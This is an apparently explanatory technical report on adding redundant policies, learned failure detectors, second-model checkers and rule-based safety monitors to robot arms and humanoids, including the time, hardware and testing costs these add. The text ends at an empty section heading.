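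The success rate fell to 2.7% with random switching, although four of the five policies succeeded more than half the time on their own. Das and colleagues attribute this to the policies behaving incompatibly. For example, one may leave the arm in a position from which the next cannot continue. On the real arm, the three policies took the same observations and output actions in the same format, and switching between them caused no visible jerks. So the more the policies differ, the more a robot may depend on its router choosing well.

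### What the policies still share

The real-arm result shows how much turn-taking can help, but it isn't evidence about mixing providers, because π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST all come from Physical Intelligence. The simulation used a more varied set, but four of its five policies are versions of OpenVLA. Neither set would give a buyer much protection against a flaw in the models the policies were built from.

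The router is also a new part that every robot shares. If the critic and its Qwen model miss a transparent tub, the router may choose the policy that works best on an empty shelf, and it will do so on every robot that meets such a tub. A faulty router update would reach the whole fleet at once. An update to one of the policies could also lead the router to choose the wrong one, because the critic's estimates describe the old version. A maker therefore needs to retest the router whenever any provider changes a model, and give the robot a safe default in case the router stops working.

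Outages are easier to handle. A router can leave out a policy that doesn't respond, and a composed system can give all the weight to the one that remains. Neither method offers much protection against tampering, because a compromised policy affects every movement in a composed system and acts in a routed one whenever the critic selects it.

Both studies measured task success rather than joint failures. Even after a large gain in success, robots in a fleet that share the same router and policies will probably fail on the same tubs as each other.

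### Copies, repeated samples and planners

Training several similar networks is much easier than obtaining policies from several companies. In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15 networks of the same design for each of several simulated chemistry tasks, in which an arm lifted a vessel, moved it between instruments or inserted a vial into a rack. Each network started from different random values and learned from a random quarter of 4,000 demonstrations, which software had generated from 10 human ones. The robot carried out the average of the networks' actions.

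| System | Lift | Move | Insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 network | 75.7% | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| 5 networks | 83.3% | 63.7% | 51.7% |
| 10 networks | 93.0% | 69.0% | 55.0% |
| 15 networks | 92.0% | 83.0% | 42.0% |
| 15 networks with a rule-based backup | 98.0% | 96.7% | 68.0% |

Averaging helped here, probably because the networks had all learned much the same movements from related demonstrations. On the insertion task, however, 15 networks did worse than 10. Jones and colleagues suggest that larger groups produce smaller, overcautious movements, so the robot runs out of time. This looks like a mild form of the bottle problem, since averaging movements in different directions partly cancels them out.

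The backup in the last row is a conventional controller that follows fixed steps, and it is the only part of the system with a different design. It takes over when the networks' actions differ too much for too long. On the moving task with five networks, it raised success from 63.7% to as much as 98.3%, far more than adding similar networks did.

The robot switches to the backup only when the networks disagree enough. On the insertion task, they sometimes agreed too closely to trigger the switch even though a vial ended up slightly misplaced in the rack. Three copies of one model have the same weakness, because they can all wrongly agree that a shelf is empty. All 15 networks were also given the vessel's coordinates, so wrong coordinates would have misled them all.

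Repeated sampling needs even fewer resources. A generative policy can start from several random chunks to produce several movements for one scene, and a program can then choose one from the largest group of similar paths. This protects against occasional bad samples, such as a movement that falls between two good routes. If one sample in ten goes wrong at random, at least two of three will be wrong about 2.8% of the time. Repeated sampling does not help with a scene that the policy handles badly every time, because every sample comes from the same weights. Chen found a similar pattern when comparing repeated answers with answers from different language models.

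A robot can also have two models that do different jobs, but this does not provide redundancy. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a planner gives a VLA written instructions for each step, and both models have to work. If the planner chooses the right step 95% of the time and the VLA completes it 90% of the time, the step succeeds about 86% of the time. Buying the two models from different providers would not in itself change that success rate, and it could make the robot worse if the VLA follows the new planner's wording less well. In the paper's tests, a VLA fine-tuned on the simulator's own demonstrations performed worst, probably because it followed instructions less reliably after the fine-tuning.

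A second planner beside the first would add redundancy, and a program could compare their choices more easily than two paths around a bottle.

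## Can a second model or a conventional monitor catch the first model's mistakes?

A second model or a conventional monitor can catch many of a robot policy's mistakes, but every kind of checker misses some. Checkers that resemble the policy tend to miss its confident mistakes. Monitors that enforce limits on speed, force and distance fail for different reasons than a neural network does, but they cannot detect harm caused by actions within those limits.

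Cross-checking, in which one channel acts and another approves, avoids much of the trouble that arises when policies vote on movements. The checker doesn't need to plan its own route, so it can approve a path on either side of a bottle.

### Why approving an action can be easier than choosing it

Producing a path around the bottle took a large network and many demonstrations, but checking it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. A program computes the gripper's distance from the bottle at each point and blocks any path that comes closer than 5 cm. Similarly, a camera image may clearly show whether a cube is in the gripper, even if the cube was hard to pick up.

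The advantage has limits. The program needs the bottle's position, and if the cameras miss a clear tub, the program will approve a path straight through it. A checker meant to prevent a collision also has to judge early, and it is harder to tell from the first half-second of a reach whether a grasp will succeed than to judge a finished grasp.

Harm can occur when the policy fails and the checker approves the action. If a policy fails on 5% of attempts and the checker blocks 80% of those failures, 1% of attempts still end in an unblocked failure. The 80% has to come from tests on that policy's own failures, because a checker with a good record in general may do much worse on them if the same scenes are hard for both.

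The table orders four kinds of checker from the least independent of the policy to the most.

| Checker | What it may share with the policy | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that uses the policy's internal signals | Cameras, image encoder, training data, weights | Mistakes that look normal inside the policy |
| Separate vision-language model | Cameras, often the image encoder | Mistakes unlike those it learned to detect, and fast ones |
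| Model from another provider | Cameras, probably much training data | Mistakes that both providers' models make |
| Non-learned monitor | Some sensors | Harmful acts that break no limit |

### Detectors that use the policy's own signals

*SAFE* (2025) starts from a plot of the π0-FAST network's internal features during ten simulated tasks. Features from failing runs gathered in one region, whatever the task. In one run, the features stayed outside that region until the arm dropped a pot.

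The researchers then trained a small network, with one or two layers, to turn the features from a VLA's final layer into a failure score at each step. They trained it on recordings of successful and failed runs, with one label for each run. An alarm goes off when the score crosses a threshold, which the researchers set using successful runs. If they choose a false-alarm rate of 10%, no more than about 10% of new successful runs should set off the alarm. This limit holds only if the new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, which came from familiar tasks.

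The main measure was the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 50% for guessing. Averaged over four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark, the better of the detector's two versions reached 78% on tasks absent from its training, compared with about 74% for the best alternative method. With OpenVLA, the detector reached 73%. It therefore does better than guessing, but it ranks a successful run as worse than a failed one in more than a fifth of pairs. One version also did best on recordings of π0-FAST controlling a real arm, which included 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

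Recordings of failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) detects failures without them by combining two signals. The first is the distance between the policy's internal features and those its fine-tuning data produced, which tends to be large in unfamiliar scenes. The second is the disagreement between successive action chunks. A policy that outputs 16 actions and executes eight before it runs again has two predictions for the next eight. If these keep disagreeing, the policy is probably in trouble. The method divides the disagreement by the arm's speed, because a centimetre of disagreement matters more in slow, precise work. Either signal can set off the alarm.

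Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks. They scored detectors from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more failures and raising fewer false alarms. The combined detector scored between 0.63 and 1.00, depending on the task and policy, and added one to three milliseconds. Comparing action chunks worked well when the arm became jerky, while the feature signal tended to do better when the policy kept repeating a failed action. Each signal did badly on some tasks, which is a reason to combine them.

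Both signals can miss a mistake that is internally consistent within the policy. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a policy confidently stopping or ignoring an instruction. A clear tub might produce unusual features and set off the alarm. But if the image encoder barely registers the plastic, the features will look like those of an empty shelf, and the arm will move smoothly into the tub.

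These detectors also depend on the policy's features, and a new version of the policy may produce different ones. The maker would then have to collect the statistics again or retrain the detector. A closed provider may not give access to the features. Anyone who tampers with the policy's weights also alters the signals that the detector uses.

### A separate vision-language model

A separate model judges the scene from its own features. In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) built one by fine-tuning LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters. For training data, they took simulated runs that would have succeeded and spoiled them by shifting, turning or freezing the arm. For each spoiled run they searched for a correction and kept it only if the task then succeeded in simulation. This produced about 131,000 failures with corrections, and they added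 about 56,000 examples without failures.

Every ten steps, the checker takes over from the VLA and looks for a failure. If it detects one, it outputs a corrective movement, and control then returns to the VLA. Each system made 75 attempts across three simulated tasks with cubes.

| Policy | Successes alone | Successes with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 11 of 75 | 28 of 75 |
| π0-FAST | 59 of 75 | 62 of 75 |
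| OpenVLA-OFT | 68 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The weakest policy improved the most. The three extra successes for π0-FAST could easily be chance, and these results do not show that the method works on a physical robot. The checker also raised OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate from 53% to 71% on objects absent from the checker's training data, such as a sphere and a charger.

This checker is less independent of the VLA than it seems. It uses the SigLIP image encoder, as OpenVLA and the π0 family do, and in the tests it used the same camera view as the VLA. But Lin, Duan and colleagues retrained the encoder along with the rest of the checker, and the checker's main difference from the VLA is that it was trained on failures. They note that it corrects movement errors but not errors about objects. It would probably not flag an arm that smoothly picks up the wrong box.

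### A checker from another provider

The fine-tuned checker takes more work to set up than an off-the-shelf model, but it was more accurate in a test by Lin, Duan and colleagues. They gave 1,712 simulated cases to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, with detailed instructions and an example. GPT-4o correctly judged whether a failure had occurred in 70% of the cases, Gemini in 62% and Qwen in 24%, compared with 91% for the fine-tuned checker.

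Those figures make the models from other providers look better than they should. Qwen always answered "no failure", so its 24% accuracy means that only 24% of the cases can have been successes. A checker that always answered "failure" would have been right on 76%, more often than GPT-4o. The scores therefore don't show whether GPT-4o and Gemini could tell successes from failures. Correcting an action was harder than judging it. GPT-4o identified the right kind of failure in only 20% of cases, and its proposed corrections pointed in directions almost unrelated to the right ones.

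Agia reports better results from GPT-4o when it works beside a faster monitor. In his system, Sentinel, one monitor compares successive action chunks, much as VLA-FAIL does, but samples many possible chunks each time. The other, a vision-language model, gets the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and labels the run as fine or failing. His group trained a diffusion policy for each task, so the policies probably have less in common with GPT-4o than most VLAs do.

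The two monitors caught different failures. In simulated tests where the policies mostly failed without erratic movement, such as by stalling or drifting away, comparing chunks caught 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, with a reported 7% increase in false alarms. Agia also tested the monitors on ten successful and ten failed runs of a real robot pushing a chair into place. Comparing chunks caught eight failures, GPT-4o caught nine, and together they caught all ten with one false alarm. Twenty runs are too few for a precise figure, but the pattern is plausible because the monitors use different evidence.

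A model's accuracy as a monitor can depend heavily on whether it sees a single image or video. When GPT-4o received a single image from a box-closing task, it labelled every run a failure, including the successful ones. With video, it passed 91% of the successful runs and caught 77% of the failures. It took 14 seconds on average to respond, which may be acceptable for a robot that has stalled but is too slow to prevent a collision. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, but a maker would have to test them on its own robot.

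### Judges that favour similar models

A checker from another company is not necessarily impartial. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions without an answer key. Every model also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers used those answers to measure each model's accuracy and how similar each pair of models was.

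The similarity measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, by chance they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.800 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The version Goel and colleagues used also accounts for the probability each model assigns to every option.

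Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Part of this was deserved, because good models tend to resemble good judges. But the link remained for all nine judges after the researchers allowed for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had been right more often on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). Judges also favored similar models from outside their own company or model family.

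A likely explanation is that a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. A robot's checker has no answer key when it judges a plan from its own knowledge of what is safe. If the planner and the checker both wrongly treat a plastic container as safe to heat, the checker will approve the plan. So a maker should choose a checker that makes different mistakes from the policy or planner. Goel and colleagues also found, as the leaderboard study did, that more capable models made more similar errors, so a more capable checker is not necessarily more independent.

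The study is limited as evidence about robots because the judges marked text, and because it measured average marks, which don't show how often a judge passed a particular wrong answer. Its results probably apply best to planners, whose output is also text. Kim and colleagues describe language models that review a household robot's plan before the robot moves. They list mistakes the review should catch, such as throwing away something the owner wanted to keep or placing a hot pan on wood. They cite earlier work on such reviewers but report no results of their own.

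If three reviewers each caught 70% of bad plans independently, letting any one of them block a plan would stop 97% of the bad plans, while requiring a majority would stop 78%. Blocking on a single objection would also reject more good plans. If the reviewers resembled each other, both rules would add less to the 70% that one reviewer catches.

Kim and colleagues recommend that a checker share no weights or training objectives with the model it checks, and as little training data as possible. They admit that this may be hard to achieve with models from different sources, and they call for ways to measure how dependent two models are. They also want the checker to use explicit outputs, such as plans, paths and commands. By that standard, the detectors in SAFE and VLA-FAIL are useful for early warning but poorly suited to serve as independent checkers.

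### Monitors without a learned model

An engineer can avoid much of this dependence by writing the checker by hand. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the machine while a simple, thoroughly analysed controller stands by. A third component tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the complex controller, which could be a VLA, but they must prove that the switch comes early enough.

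For a robot arm, the simple controller might only brake. Whatever the policy was trying to do, the arm's stopping distance is its speed multiplied by the reaction time, plus the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.05 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the arm travels 5 cm before it starts to brake and 10 cm while braking. The monitor must switch to the simple controller while an obstacle is still more than 15 cm away. At half the speed, the stopping distance is 5 cm.

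The rule-based backup that Jones and colleagues used for chemistry tasks resembles Simplex, but it took over only when the networks disagreed. Simplex switches to its backup based on the robot's physical state, whether or not the networks agree.

Kim and colleagues make a similar case for robots that use foundation models. They argue that training a model to behave safely improves its typical behaviour but leaves nothing outside the model to stop it when it meets a hazard its training did not cover. Catastrophes are also rare in training data. The researchers propose two gates that no command can bypass. The decision gate checks what each plan means, perhaps with the help of a language model. The action gate enforces physical limits on each command just before it reaches the motors. They support this proposal with reasoning and examples but do not measure how many accidents the gates would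 prevent.

The action gate fails for different reasons than the policy does. A misleading sign or a gap in the training data can cause the policy to fail but doesn't change the gate's speed limit. The gate can still fail if an engineer enters the wrong limit or the model of the arm's dynamics is inaccurate. It may also depend on the same sensors as the policy. A distance limit won't prevent a collision with a clear tub that no sensor detects, although a force limit will stop the gripper soon after it touches the tub.

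A care robot might bring a patient tablets meant for the patient in the next bed. Even if the robot stays within every limit on speed, force and distance, the patient could still be seriously harmed.

A conventional check could still catch the error if someone had foreseen it. Without using a learned model, the robot could scan the barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband and withhold the cup unless both match the prescription. But an engineer has to write a rule for each hazard, and a home contains far more hazards than anyone will list. A language model may recognise some hazards that no rule covers, so it makes sense to use one alongside the written rules even though it is less reliable.

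### What a robot can do after a disagreement

A disagreement between a policy and a single checker doesn't show which is wrong, as with the golf cart's two distance sensors. The robot therefore needs a default that is acceptable whichever one is wrong, and for many robot arms that default is to stop.

With a third channel, two can outvote one. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* proposes using four modules to tolerate one that behaves arbitrarily. The fourth is necessary when the modules must agree among themselves, because a faulty module could send different outputs to different partners. Three are enough if a reliable voter receives every output directly, but the whole system then depends on the voter. The paper models its design on the Space Shuttle, which ran four computers in sync, excluded any that disagreed with the others, and carried a fifth, independent computer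 as a backup.

Majority voting is risky when the minority reports a danger. The same paper describes a hypothetical self-driving car with five modules, four of which identify an object in the road as a harmless plastic bag while one identifies it as a person, so the car drives on. The paper presents this as a success because the object is a bag. If it were a person, the vote would have overruled the only correct warning, and a mistaken majority is more likely when the models share errors. For decisions that could injure someone, it is safer to let one credible warning slow the robot while it gathers more evidence.

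Stopping can also be dangerous. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A rule against hot objects near children could make the robot freeze while still holding the pan. They would instead have the robot slow down, keep a wider distance, such as 1 metre when 0.3 metres would be enough to avoid a collision, and put the pan somewhere farther away. If it cannot keep that distance, it rejects the plan or asks a person. This requires the checker to output where the danger is and how far away the robot should stay, not just a veto.

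### One disagreement on an arm and on a humanoid

Suppose an arm in the warehouse is about to reach along a shelf. Its policy detects nothing there, but a checker from another provider detects a transparent tub. If the checker finishes before the arm moves, the arm waits, and a scale under the shelf can act as a third channel. If the scale registers a weight, two of the three channels indicate an object, so the program rejects the path and requests a new one. If the scale registers nothing, the tub may be a reflection or too light to measure, so the arm can approach slowly with a low force limit or leave the shelf to a person.

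If the warning arrives when the gripper is 30 cm from the tub and moving towards it at 1 metre per second, the arm can stop about 15 cm short. Its brakes then hold the joints still. A gripper that is carrying something has to keep its hold, so the safe response is to stop the arm without cutting all power.

On a humanoid, the same disagreement takes more work. Suppose the tub has fallen into an aisle and the humanoid is walking towards it at 0.8 metres per second with a crate in its arms. Cutting the power would make it fall, and freezing its legs in the middle of a step could do the same. A common approximation treats the walking robot as an upside-down pendulum. To come to rest, it has to place a foot ahead of its centre of mass by roughly

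speed × √(height of the centre of mass / gravity)

A robot moving forward at 0.8 metres per second, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, needs support 0.8 × √(0.9 / 9.81) metres, or about 24 cm, ahead of its centre of mass to stop. If the foot on the floor reaches only 10 cm ahead, the robot has to take another step before it can stand still.

If the warning comes when the tub is 1 metre away, the response can be almost as simple as the arm's. The program blocks the policy's route, and a separate balance controller keeps the robot upright by having it take one or two shorter steps while the arms hold on to the crate. The scale is no help here, so the third channel might be an ultrasonic sensor. If the warning comes when the tub is 20 cm away, the next foot has to land about where the tub is. The robot must then step over it or to one side, which requires a footstep planner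 that still works and an estimate of the tub's position.

Timing also matters more for the humanoid. If the checker took 14 seconds, as GPT-4o did on average in Agia's tests, the robot would have walked about 11 metres before the warning came. A slow model can review the route before the robot sets off, but a faster monitor has to check the floor while the robot walks.

A veto also can't keep the robot standing if its balance controller is faulty. The arm can rely on its brakes if its controller fails, but a humanoid needs working control for as long as it stands. The maker would need a second balance controller of a different design, which could at least lower the robot to its knees.

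## What do extra models cost in time, hardware and performance?

A robot with a recent computer can usually run a second planner or policy in time, but a second foundation model does not fit into the loop that drives the joints. Computing time is the drawback most likely to shrink. Extra models also cause false stops, need repeated testing and can be weaker than the main model, and better chips do little about these problems.

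### How much time each layer has

In the warehouse, a planner that picks the next box can take a second or two, because the arm needs several seconds to move the current one. A policy has to deliver its next action chunk before the current chunk runs out, usually within tenths of a second to about a second. A joint controller running at 1 kHz has one millisecond to compute each command.

Foundation models are far too slow for that last deadline. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculated the shortest time π0 could take on various chips with perfectly efficient software. It was 3.2 ms (more than three joint-control cycles) on NVIDIA's B100, a data-centre processor, and 53 ms on the Jetson AGX Thor, which NVIDIA makes for robots.

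The joint loop also needs regular timing. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera pipeline managed in the usual way, with a general-purpose processor handing work to the graphics chip. Its processing time varied by 1.70 ms, which is longer than a whole joint-control cycle. The researchers cut the variation to 0.01 ms by keeping the loop on the graphics chip. They also made the steps run one at a time, because parallel work makes the chip's timing less predictable.

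Very small networks need much less computation. One pass through a million parameters takes about two million arithmetic operations, so a thousand passes a second take about two billion operations, which an ordinary processor core can handle. A humanoid could therefore run a second balance controller of a different design without much extra hardware.

### When times add up

Models that run at the same time on separate hardware take as long as the slowest one, and models that run one after another take the sum of their times. Two detectors that need 40 ms and 70 ms finish in 70 ms on two chips and in 110 ms if they run in turn on one. A two-out-of-three vote can finish before its slowest model, because the program can act as soon as two outputs agree. A checker that reviews a finished path can't start until the policy has produced it, so its time always adds to the policy's.

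*SWAP* runs only the policy its router chooses, so it adds no policy calls. But the router must process a new image with a three-billion-parameter model before each choice, and the robot must keep every candidate policy in memory.

Cao and colleagues timed two policies in simulation, separately and composed. One took 0.09 s per chunk, the other 0.06 s, and the composition 0.13 s. That is closer to the sum of the two times, 0.15 s, than to the slower policy's time, probably because both ran on the same chip.

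A chunk of 16 actions at 20 actions a second lasts 0.8 s, so 0.13 s of computing fits easily. If the robot stands still while it computes, each cycle takes 0.93 s, about 4% longer than the 0.89 s the slower policy would need alone. If the robot computes while it moves, it loses no time, but each new chunk starts from an image that is 0.13 s old. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 6.5 cm in that time, compared with 4.5 cm for the slower policy alone. That difference could matter when the gripper has to pass 5 cm from a bottle.

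### Do two policies fit on one robot?

Most published timings come from desktop graphics cards, which use too much power for many robots. The rover-docking policy in *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) took 225 ms on a 575-watt desktop card, and its theoretical minimum on the 130-watt Jetson Thor is 340 ms. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for π0 on Thor and its predecessor, the Jetson AGX Orin. For some chips, it also includes timings after compiling the model, which converts its code into routines optimised for one chip. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* has timings for a newer version of NVIDIA's policy, and a developer posted others on NVIDIA's forum in *Real-Time Inference on Thor & RTX Pi0.5/GR00T N1.6/1.7*.

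| Policy | Computer | Time per call | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Orin | 921 ms | measured |
| π0 | Thor | 246 ms, or 163 ms compiled | measured |
| π0 | Thor | 53 ms | theoretical minimum |
| π0 | Thor | 46 ms | developer's own claim |
| GR00T N1.7 | Thor | 126 ms, or 105 ms compiled | measured, one camera |
| Rover docking | Thor | 340 ms | theoretical minimum |

The developer's figure of 46 ms is shorter than the theoretical minimum from Jiang and colleagues, who assumed three cameras. The developer may have used fewer images or a setup that was easier in some other way, so the measured times are safer for planning.

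Compiled versions of π0 and GR00T N1.7 would take about 268 ms to run one after the other on Thor. That is fast enough for a robot that carries out full 0.8 s chunks, or one that carries out only half of each chunk and needs a new one every 0.4 s. It is too slow for a robot that needs a new chunk every 100 ms, but each policy would be too slow for that even on its own.

Orin has much less spare capacity. π0 alone takes 921 ms, longer than the 0.8 s chunk lasts, although Zhou and colleagues report no compiled time for Orin. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) estimates that running π0.5 at five calls a second already approaches or exceeds Orin's practical limit. A pair of such policies could manage two or three calls a second at best.

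Policies that write out their reasoning before they act are too slow on either board. *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) reports delays 200 to 300 times the limit for a robot making ten decisions a second, which works out to 20 to 30 seconds per decision.

### Memory, power and price

A robot's computer usually has enough memory to hold several models. At two bytes per parameter, π0.5 takes up 6.7 GB and OpenVLA 14 GB, and Jiang and colleagues put π0 at 5.1 GB. Together they need about 26 GB. Thor has 128 GB of memory and the Orin that Zhou and colleagues tested has 64 GB, though the robot's other programs also need some of that memory.

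Memory speed matters more, because the chip reads the policy's weights repeatedly to generate each action. Thor can read 273 GB a second, while the desktop RTX 4090 reads about 1,000. Two policies on one board compete for this bandwidth. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect within a single policy, π0, when they ran its two halves partly at the same time. This made π0 1.32 times faster on the RTX 4090 but only 1.04 times faster on Thor. So running two policies in parallel on one robot computer will probably take nearly as long as running them one after the other.

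A second board would let the models run fully in parallel, and would keep working if the first board broke. Zhou and colleagues list Thor at $3,400, about a third of the price of a Unitree G1 humanoid, which they put at nearly $10,000. Thor can draw up to 130 watts, according to NVIDIA. A robot that uses 500 watts on average would run for two hours on a 1,000 watt-hour battery, and adding a second Thor at full power would shorten that to about 1 hour 35 minutes. Makers can cap Orin at 15, 30 or 50 watts, as *Cross-Platform Scaling of Vision-Language-Action Models from Edge to Cloud GPUs* (2025) describes, but lower caps slow its processors.

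Storing a model's weights with fewer bits, known as quantization, saves memory but may not save time. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) found that quantization cut memory use by a factor of two to three, but every 4-bit version tested on Thor was slower than the 16-bit original, by up to 1.9 times. Some 4-bit versions that seemed to lose nothing on the usual LIBERO tasks succeeded 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points less often when the lighting, camera position or other conditions changed. A policy quantized to make room for a second one therefore has to be tested again.

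A small second model is easier to fit. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a policy that runs 32 times a second on an RTX 4090 and uses less than 1 GB of memory, although this desktop result doesn't establish its speed on Thor. Extra samples from the policy already on board add the least overhead, but also the least diversity. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy could generate about six candidate movements at once on Orin, or ten on Thor, with little extra delay, because the candidates share one pass over the images.

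### Late answers

An average time doesn't show how late the slowest answers are. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) examines Autoware, open-source software for self-driving cars. Autoware has a 20 ms deadline for locating the car, and runs perception every 100 ms and control every 30 ms. Its computing times vary with the number of objects in the scene and with whatever else the chip is doing. Yano and Azumi conclude that nobody can rule out an occasional missed deadline, so the vehicle needs an emergency manoeuvre that works when one occurs.

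A robot with a second model also needs a rule for when that model answers late. If the robot goes ahead without the second model's check, it loses protection in cluttered scenes, where computing takes longest and mistakes are probably more common. If it treats a late answer as a veto, it will stop more often in those scenes.

### Models in the cloud

A model on a remote server uses none of the robot's memory and little of its power. Two providers' models run on separate hardware, so running both at once takes only as long as the slower one. The delay comes mostly from the network. Jiang and colleagues estimate that π0 on a B100 server would respond in 8 ms over fast WiFi, 28 ms over 5G and 273 ms over 4G with a distant data centre. The B100 accounts for about 3 ms of each. Even the longest of these delays is shorter than a 0.8 s action chunk, and it would matter little for a planner. Much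 larger models take longer, whatever the connection.

These estimates assume a steady connection. A robot that loses its link in an aisle gets no answer, and requiring two remote models to agree makes missing answers more likely. If each service is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and the outages never overlap, a robot that needs both services will be without one of them for about 17.5 hours a year. If either service is enough and the outages are independent, the robot can expect to have neither for about half a minute a year. But a failed WiFi access point cuts off both services, and it may fail more often than either provider does.

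The robot therefore still needs an onboard fallback, even if it is only a rule for putting down what it is holding. A server inside the building avoids the long-distance link. Jiang and colleagues calculate that an RTX 4090 connected by WiFi would respond sooner than a Thor on the robot.

### The price of false stops

If a checker compares the policy's output with its own once a second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of checks, the robot stops 3.6 times an hour, or about 29 times in an eight-hour shift. Thirty robot arms would stop a total of 108 times an hour. If a person needs two minutes to clear each stop, that is 3.6 hours of work every hour, which takes four people.

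The checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0035% to cause only one false stop per shift. That is very low for a learned model, and 99.9% agreement falls far short of it.

Requiring two disagreements in a row before the robot stops reduces false stops. However, successive errors aren't independent, because the glare that caused the first is usually still there a second later. If a spurious disagreement persists into the next check 20% of the time, the robot still stops falsely 0.7 times an hour, compared with once in about 280 hours if the errors were independent. The second check also takes a second, in which a gripper at full speed travels a metre. A sensible compromise is to slow down at the first disagreement and stop at the second.

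An operator who clears false alarms all day may also start to approve everything, including real alarms. If the policy makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 hours, the original checker raises about 360 false alarms for each real one.

### When the second model is worse

The second-best model may perform much worse than the best one. In the real-arm tests for SWAP, even the second-best policy failed more than half the time when used alone, so it would have been a poor backup and even less suitable for judging other models.

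Requiring models to agree throws away some correct outputs, as the unanimous rule did with object detectors. If the first model is right in 95% of cases and the second in 85%, a robot that acts only when both give the same output will reject a correct output from the first model in at least 10% of cases.

| | Right | Wrong | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Agreement required, failures independent | 81% | up to 0.75% | about 18% |
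| Agreement required, both fail together on 3% | 83% | up to 3% | 14% |

In the last row, the robot loses 12 percentage points of correct outputs to avoid at least 2 points of wrong ones. This may be worthwhile for handling medicine but not for moving boxes. The robot can recover some of the stopped cases by looking again from another angle. A checker that can stop the robot only for specific dangers, such as a person in the way, will interrupt far less than one that must approve every choice.

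Making room for the second model can also lower the first model's success rate. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit version of OpenVLA ran 1.14 times faster, but its success rate on LIBERO fell from 76.5% to 67.7%. On a real arm, π0.5 ran 1.28 times faster when it reused intermediate results, and its success rate fell from 76% to 70% in 50 trials, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Adapting and validating each model

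Each model needs data and its own training before it can control a particular robot. Cao and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations with one graphics card takes more than five hours for a diffusion policy and more than eight for the larger RDT. Collecting the demonstrations often costs more than the computing. A maker can reuse one set for both policies if their formats allow it, but both then inherit the same gaps in the data, which loses some of the diversity the second policy was meant to add.

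Combining models requires its own data. SWAP's router learned from 180 recorded runs, which covered only three policies and three short tasks. At the same rate, 20 tasks would take 1,200 runs, although some could come from tests the maker has to do anyway. Cao and colleagues estimate that finding the weights for composition on a real arm takes about 90 minutes per task, trying nine weights 20 times each at 30 seconds per attempt. For 20 tasks, that is 30 hours of robot time.

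Engineers also have to get each model to run well on the robot's computer. For GR00T N1.7 on Thor, Jetson AI Lab describes a script that exports each part of the network, calibrates it on real robot data, builds a version for the chip, and checks its output against the original. Fixstars, which optimises software for such chips and so has an interest in a high figure, advises allowing four to eight engineer-weeks for each generation of hardware. A second model with a different design will need much of this work again.

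Safety validation grows fastest as models are added. If a robot must keep working with any one, two or all three of its models, it has seven possible arrangements, and each model is part of four. With quarterly updates from each provider, the maker has to retest four arrangements after each of 12 updates a year. That makes 48 rounds of testing, compared with four for a single model. A maker can reduce this by freezing versions for a year or permitting fewer arrangements, but freezing versions delays the providers' fixes.

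Retesting also has to cover the software around the model. When Bukhari and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of π0.5 on one set of computing routines, a single camera frame produced a number too large for the 16-bit format. The server crashed, and every remaining attempt in that run counted as a failure. Versions quantized by other methods handled the same frame. When the researchers moved the same model files to another chip, 1% to 10% of attempts had different outcomes.

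A written limit on speed or force doesn't need the same treatment, because it doesn't change when a provider retrains its model. But an engineer has to revise it when the arm, gripper or load changes.

### Which costs will fall

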